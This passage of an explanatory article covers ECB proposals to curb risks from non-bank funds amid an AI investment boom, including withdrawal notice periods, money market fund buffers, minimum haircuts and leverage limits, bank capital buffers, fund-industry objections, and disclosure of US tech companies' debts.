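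The ECB also said the EU should do more to classify funds by how easily they can sell their assets. This follows work by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial rules among the world's largest economies but can't make law.

The ECB suggested that private credit funds require longer notice for withdrawals and offer fewer withdrawal dates. A fund that has lent to data centres could need months to find a buyer for a loan, so a month's notice might not be enough. The ECB also questioned whether funds that own assets this slow to sell should be open-ended, and said the EU might have to reconsider recent rule changes that allow this.

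### Cash buffers at money market funds

Money market funds take in investors' spare cash and lend it for short periods. If AI shares fell and pension funds and insurers faced margin calls, many might withdraw from the same money market funds in the same week.

Vujčić wants these funds to hold larger liquidity buffers that are "more usable in times of stress". Fund managers may be reluctant to use their buffers. EU rules require money market funds that offer a stable price to keep at least 30% of their money in assets they can turn into cash within a week. If a fund falls below this level on a day of heavy withdrawals, its board has to consider charging or restricting investors who want to leave. Investors know this, so they may rush to withdraw before the fund reaches 30%.

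Suppose a €10 billion fund has €3.5 billion of these liquid assets. It can pay out only about €0.7 billion from them before it reaches the 30% minimum, with €2.8 billion of liquid assets left in a €9.3 billion fund. To pay out more without falling below 30%, it has to sell other assets. A higher minimum alone wouldn't solve this, since the fund would be just as reluctant to go below the new one.

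The FSB proposed reforms in 2021, but the EU had not fully implemented them by May 2026, according to the ECB. That month, the European Commission advised funds to stay well above the minimum but did not propose raising it. US regulators had already raised the weekly minimum from 30% to 50% in 2023 and removed the link between the buffer and restrictions on withdrawals.

### Haircuts, margins and leverage limits

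For hedge funds, Vujčić suggested "considering leverage limits, minimum margins or haircut requirements". He was worried about leveraged trading in government bond and repo markets (Jakubowski, 2026, *ECB calls for hedge fund leverage limits and tougher margin safeguards*).

A haircut is the difference between the value of a security and the amount a lender will advance against it. With a haircut of 2%, a fund can borrow €98 against €100 of bonds, so €2 of its own money supports a position of €100. With a haircut of 5%, the same €2 supports only €40:

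largest position = own money ÷ haircut

The table shows what happens to a fund with €2 million of its own money if it buys as many bonds as it can and their price falls by 1%.

| | 2% haircut | 5% haircut |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds it can buy | €100m | €40m |
| Loss when prices fall 1% | €1m | €0.4m |
| Own money left | €1m | €1.6m |
| Bonds it can still hold | €50m | €32m |
| Bonds it must sell | €49m | €7.6m |

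The higher haircut reduces the forced sale by about 84%, because the fund starts with fewer bonds and has to sell fewer of them for each euro it loses.

A minimum haircut also prevents lenders from lowering haircuts to compete for business in calm years and then raising them suddenly in a panic. In a 2022 survey of one large part of the US repo market, the US Office of Financial Research found that lenders applied no haircut to more than 70% of loans against US government bonds. With no haircut, the fund needs no money of its own for the trade. The 70% figure somewhat overstates the danger, because a lender may hold other collateral from the same fund.

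Margin is the equivalent deposit for derivatives. A fund that has to put down €5 for every €100 of exposure can take on less risk than one that has to put down €2. Haircuts and margins apply to a transaction, whoever makes it, whereas a leverage limit applies to a whole fund.

The collapse of Archegos in 2021 shows why regulators might want both leverage limits and minimum margins. Archegos, which managed one family's fortune, made huge bets on shares through derivatives and cost its banks more than $10 billion when it failed. A leverage limit for investment funds would not necessarily have covered it, but a minimum margin on its derivatives would have. But a fund that meets the margin on every trade can still take on too much debt overall, and the FSB recommends combining the two. *Strengthening risk monitoring and policy for non-bank leverage* (Grill, Molestina Vivar and colleagues, 2025)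 also argues for a broad set of tools that authorities can use before leverage builds up.

National authorities in the EU can already limit the leverage of hedge funds, private credit funds and other alternative investment funds. After leveraged funds had to sell UK government bonds in 2022, regulators in Ireland and Luxembourg required such funds to be able to withstand a rise of three percentage points in those bonds' yields.

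This power is less useful against many of the largest hedge funds because they are often registered in the Cayman Islands and managed from London or New York. The EU could reach them by requiring European banks to apply a minimum haircut when lending to them, but a fund might then borrow from an American bank. The ECB therefore wants a global approach and more detailed guidance from the FSB. An older FSB standard for minimum haircuts doesn't cover loans against government bonds, the market that worries the ECB most.

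Private credit funds that make loans face their own EU limits on exposure. An open-ended fund with €100 million of investors' money can have at most €175 million of exposure, and a closed-ended one €300 million. These limits may not cover a fund that mostly buys loans from other lenders, so the ECB wants supervisors to find out how many private credit funds are not covered. The limits may not change much for the funds they do cover. On a cautious reading of the ECB's estimate for euro area private debt funds, the average fund's borrowing equals 40% of its assets, which gives it about €167 million of exposure for every €100 million from investors.

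Non-banks still need cash even with less leverage. In 2024 the FSB recommended that they prepare for margin calls during market-wide stress, for instance by planning where the money would come from. The ECB said in May 2026 that the EU had not yet implemented this recommendation.

### Advice to banks' regulators and governments

By June 2026, euro area banks had committed to lend only €24.3 billion to 165 important companies in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). The companies had not yet drawn about €11 billion of that amount. The total excludes some financing booked outside the euro area. The ECB's advice to keep banks' capital buffers in place therefore has more to do with a general downturn than with loans to AI companies.

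Some of these buffers are releasable, so an authority can lower the requirement in a crisis. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of loans and must have capital equal to 11% of them, including a releasable buffer of 1%. It has exactly €11 billion of capital and then loses €1 billion on its loans. If the requirement stays at 11%, the remaining €10 billion supports only about €91 billion of loans, so the bank has to cut lending by roughly €8 billion. If the authority releases the buffer, the bank doesn't have to cut lending.

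A buffer can help in this way only if banks have built it up beforehand. Lithuania and Croatia will each raise one of their buffers by a quarter of a percentage point in 2027, and Cyprus is introducing a 1% buffer at the end of 2026. In its *Governing Council statement on macroprudential policies* (2026), the ECB found no sign that such requirements restrict lending, although banks often argue that they do. The ECB also supports simpler rules, including a proposal to merge several buffers into two, as long as banks remain as resilient as before.

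The ECB also wants countries to keep borrower-based limits, which cap mortgages relative to a borrower's income or the value of the home. Countries where house prices are rising faster may need stricter limits. Households with manageable mortgages are more likely to keep paying them if an AI slump becomes a recession, though the limits don't restrict AI debt itself.

The ECB wrote in the foreword to the November Review that fiscal consolidation, meaning smaller government deficits, is "overdue and increasingly important". In her letter, Lagarde had likewise treated sound public finances as governments' best protection. In May, the ECB had advised governments to follow the EU's budget rules, protect investment that promotes growth, and keep any help with energy bills temporary and targeted.

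Hernández de Cos (2025), the head of the Bank for International Settlements, argued in a lecture in London that high public debt and the growing role of non-banks in government bond markets require a combination of fiscal, monetary and prudential policies. Limiting hedge funds' leverage would make a sell-off less severe, but it wouldn't help France repair its public finances.

### Who can turn the advice into rules

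The ECB can't enact most of these measures. The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the European Parliament and national governments adopt them. National authorities supervise most funds, while the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates their work.

| Measure | Who mainly decides | What the ECB can do itself |
|---|---|---|
| New fund withdrawal rules | EU legislators, then national authorities | Advise and publish research |
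| Larger money market fund buffers | EU legislators | Advise and publish research |
| Leverage limits for funds | National authorities | Check how the banks it supervises lend to funds |
| Minimum haircuts and margins | EU legislators, preferably after international agreement | Check the same banks' own haircuts and margins |
| Bank capital buffers | National authorities | Set higher buffers if it thinks they are too low |
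| Borrower-based limits | National authorities, under national law | Advise |
| Smaller budget deficits | National governments, under EU budget rules | Take compliance into account before using its 2022 tool for buying a country's bonds |

The ECB has an advisory role, but it can also influence hedge funds through the banks they rely on. As a bank supervisor, it can require a large bank to hold more capital if the bank manages its lending to funds badly. This power doesn't set a common minimum for the market or cover American banks' lending outside the euro area.

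Splitting supervision between national authorities can also let managers avoid restrictions. If Ireland restricted a type of fund, they might set up the same fund in Luxembourg. The ECB therefore supports reciprocation, in which other countries apply the same restriction. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, says this would be voluntary, on a "comply or explain" basis, so a country could refuse if it gave reasons. ESMA would also get powers to recommend stricter requirements or extend existing measures. Ireland and Luxembourg, where much of Europe's fund industry is based, have resisted moving supervision to ESMA.

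Authorities also need better data to use these powers well. The ECB wants them to share data on funds more quickly, including across borders, through a common system. It also wants stricter reporting on private credit and a separate legal category for private credit funds. The data would help with another ECB proposal, an EU-wide stress test of banks and non-banks together.

In April 2026, the ECB gave its formal opinion on Commission proposals to integrate capital markets and their supervision. The next month, it argued that legislators should revise the macroprudential rules for funds alongside these proposals. In a section title of its November Review, the ECB still wrote that a "macroprudential lens is needed" across the policy framework for non-banks, so it evidently thought the work was unfinished.

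### Objections from the fund industry

Fund industry groups such as EFAMA, the European fund managers' association, have long argued that funds are not banks. A bank promises to repay every euro of a deposit, so it needs capital to absorb losses, whereas a fund's investors take the losses themselves because they are promised only a share of whatever its assets are worth.

This is a good argument against making ordinary funds hold capital as banks do, but the ECB isn't asking for that. It is concerned that forced sales harm others, such as a carmaker whose borrowing costs rise when bond funds sell bonds to raise cash. The argument is also much weaker for hedge funds, which promise to repay the banks that lend to them.

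Cost is another objection. If a €10 billion bond fund held an extra 5% of its assets in cash, and cash earned two percentage points less than bonds, its investors would lose €10 million a year. Notice periods are cheaper, but some savers would move to funds that let them withdraw their money immediately. The ECB could reply that its proposals allow authorities to choose between these measures, and that investors who stay in a fund already lose money when others leave in a panic. The May task force report includes plans for a way to evaluate whether measures for non-banks work, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). Such evaluations would help settle the argument, because authorities have little experience so far in using these tools to protect the whole system.

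Critics can also cite the ECB's own simulation, in which gates and levies reduced losses at the worst-hit funds but made no significant difference to banks' capital. This suggests that withdrawal rules would probably have only modest benefits. The simulation didn't test longer notice periods, so it doesn't show whether they would work.

A third complaint is that stricter rules would reduce investment and so defeat the purpose of the savings and investments union. The conflict is clearest for hedge funds. If a trade earns 0.1% a year after borrowing costs, the fund in the haircut example makes 5% on its own money with a 2% haircut, but only 2% with a 5% haircut. At 2%, the fund would probably stop making the trade, and governments would need other buyers for their bonds.

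The cost to governments would probably be small. If hedge funds gave up half of the roughly €250 billion of euro area government bonds that they had pledged in repos, yields would rise by about 0.05 percentage points, by the rough rule applied earlier to hyperscalers' euro bonds. That seems a reasonable price for a lower risk of sudden, forced sales, although governments would pay it every year and a panic might never come. The ECB argues that safeguards in private markets support investment, because savers who lost money in opaque private credit funds might avoid similar funds for years.

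The industry can reasonably ask legislators to see how the withdrawal rules of April 2026 work before adding more. But waiting is also risky, because the new powers are meant for use before a crisis and EU laws usually take years to pass.

### American borrowing and disclosure

Better withdrawal terms and lower leverage would make European investors less likely to sell in a panic, but they wouldn't prevent the original losses. A pension fund with plenty of cash still loses money if the data-centre bonds it owns default, and an index fund with daily withdrawals can still have a large part of its money in a few technology companies. American funds might also have to sell the same shares and bonds, which would lower prices for European owners too.

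None of the proposals would limit how much Amazon or Oracle borrows, stop Nvidia from investing in its customers, or make Meta record its guarantee on Hyperion as a liability. The ECB has no authority over these decisions. The Financial Accounting Standards Board sets US accounting rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can require listed companies to disclose more.

The disclosure measures the ECB proposed in May concern non-banks, especially private credit. They could help a supervisor find out which European funds have lent to the owner of a data centre, but not how much rent the American tenant has promised or what happens if it leaves. For those details, the supervisor would still depend on the tenant's accounts.

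The EU could ask for more information from American companies that list their bonds on European exchanges, since these companies generally have to publish a prospectus that meets EU rules. But a company could avoid such a requirement by listing the bonds elsewhere and selling them only to professional investors. Pension funds and insurers, which are among the keenest buyers, could still buy them.

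The SEC could do more by restoring a table it used to require from most listed companies, which listed their debts, leases and purchase obligations by when the payments fell due. It dropped the requirement in 2020, partly because much of the information was available elsewhere in the companies' reports. If the restored table also included guarantees and leases that have not begun, investors could compare companies without searching through the notes to their accounts, and central banks would need fewer assumptions to estimate the total.
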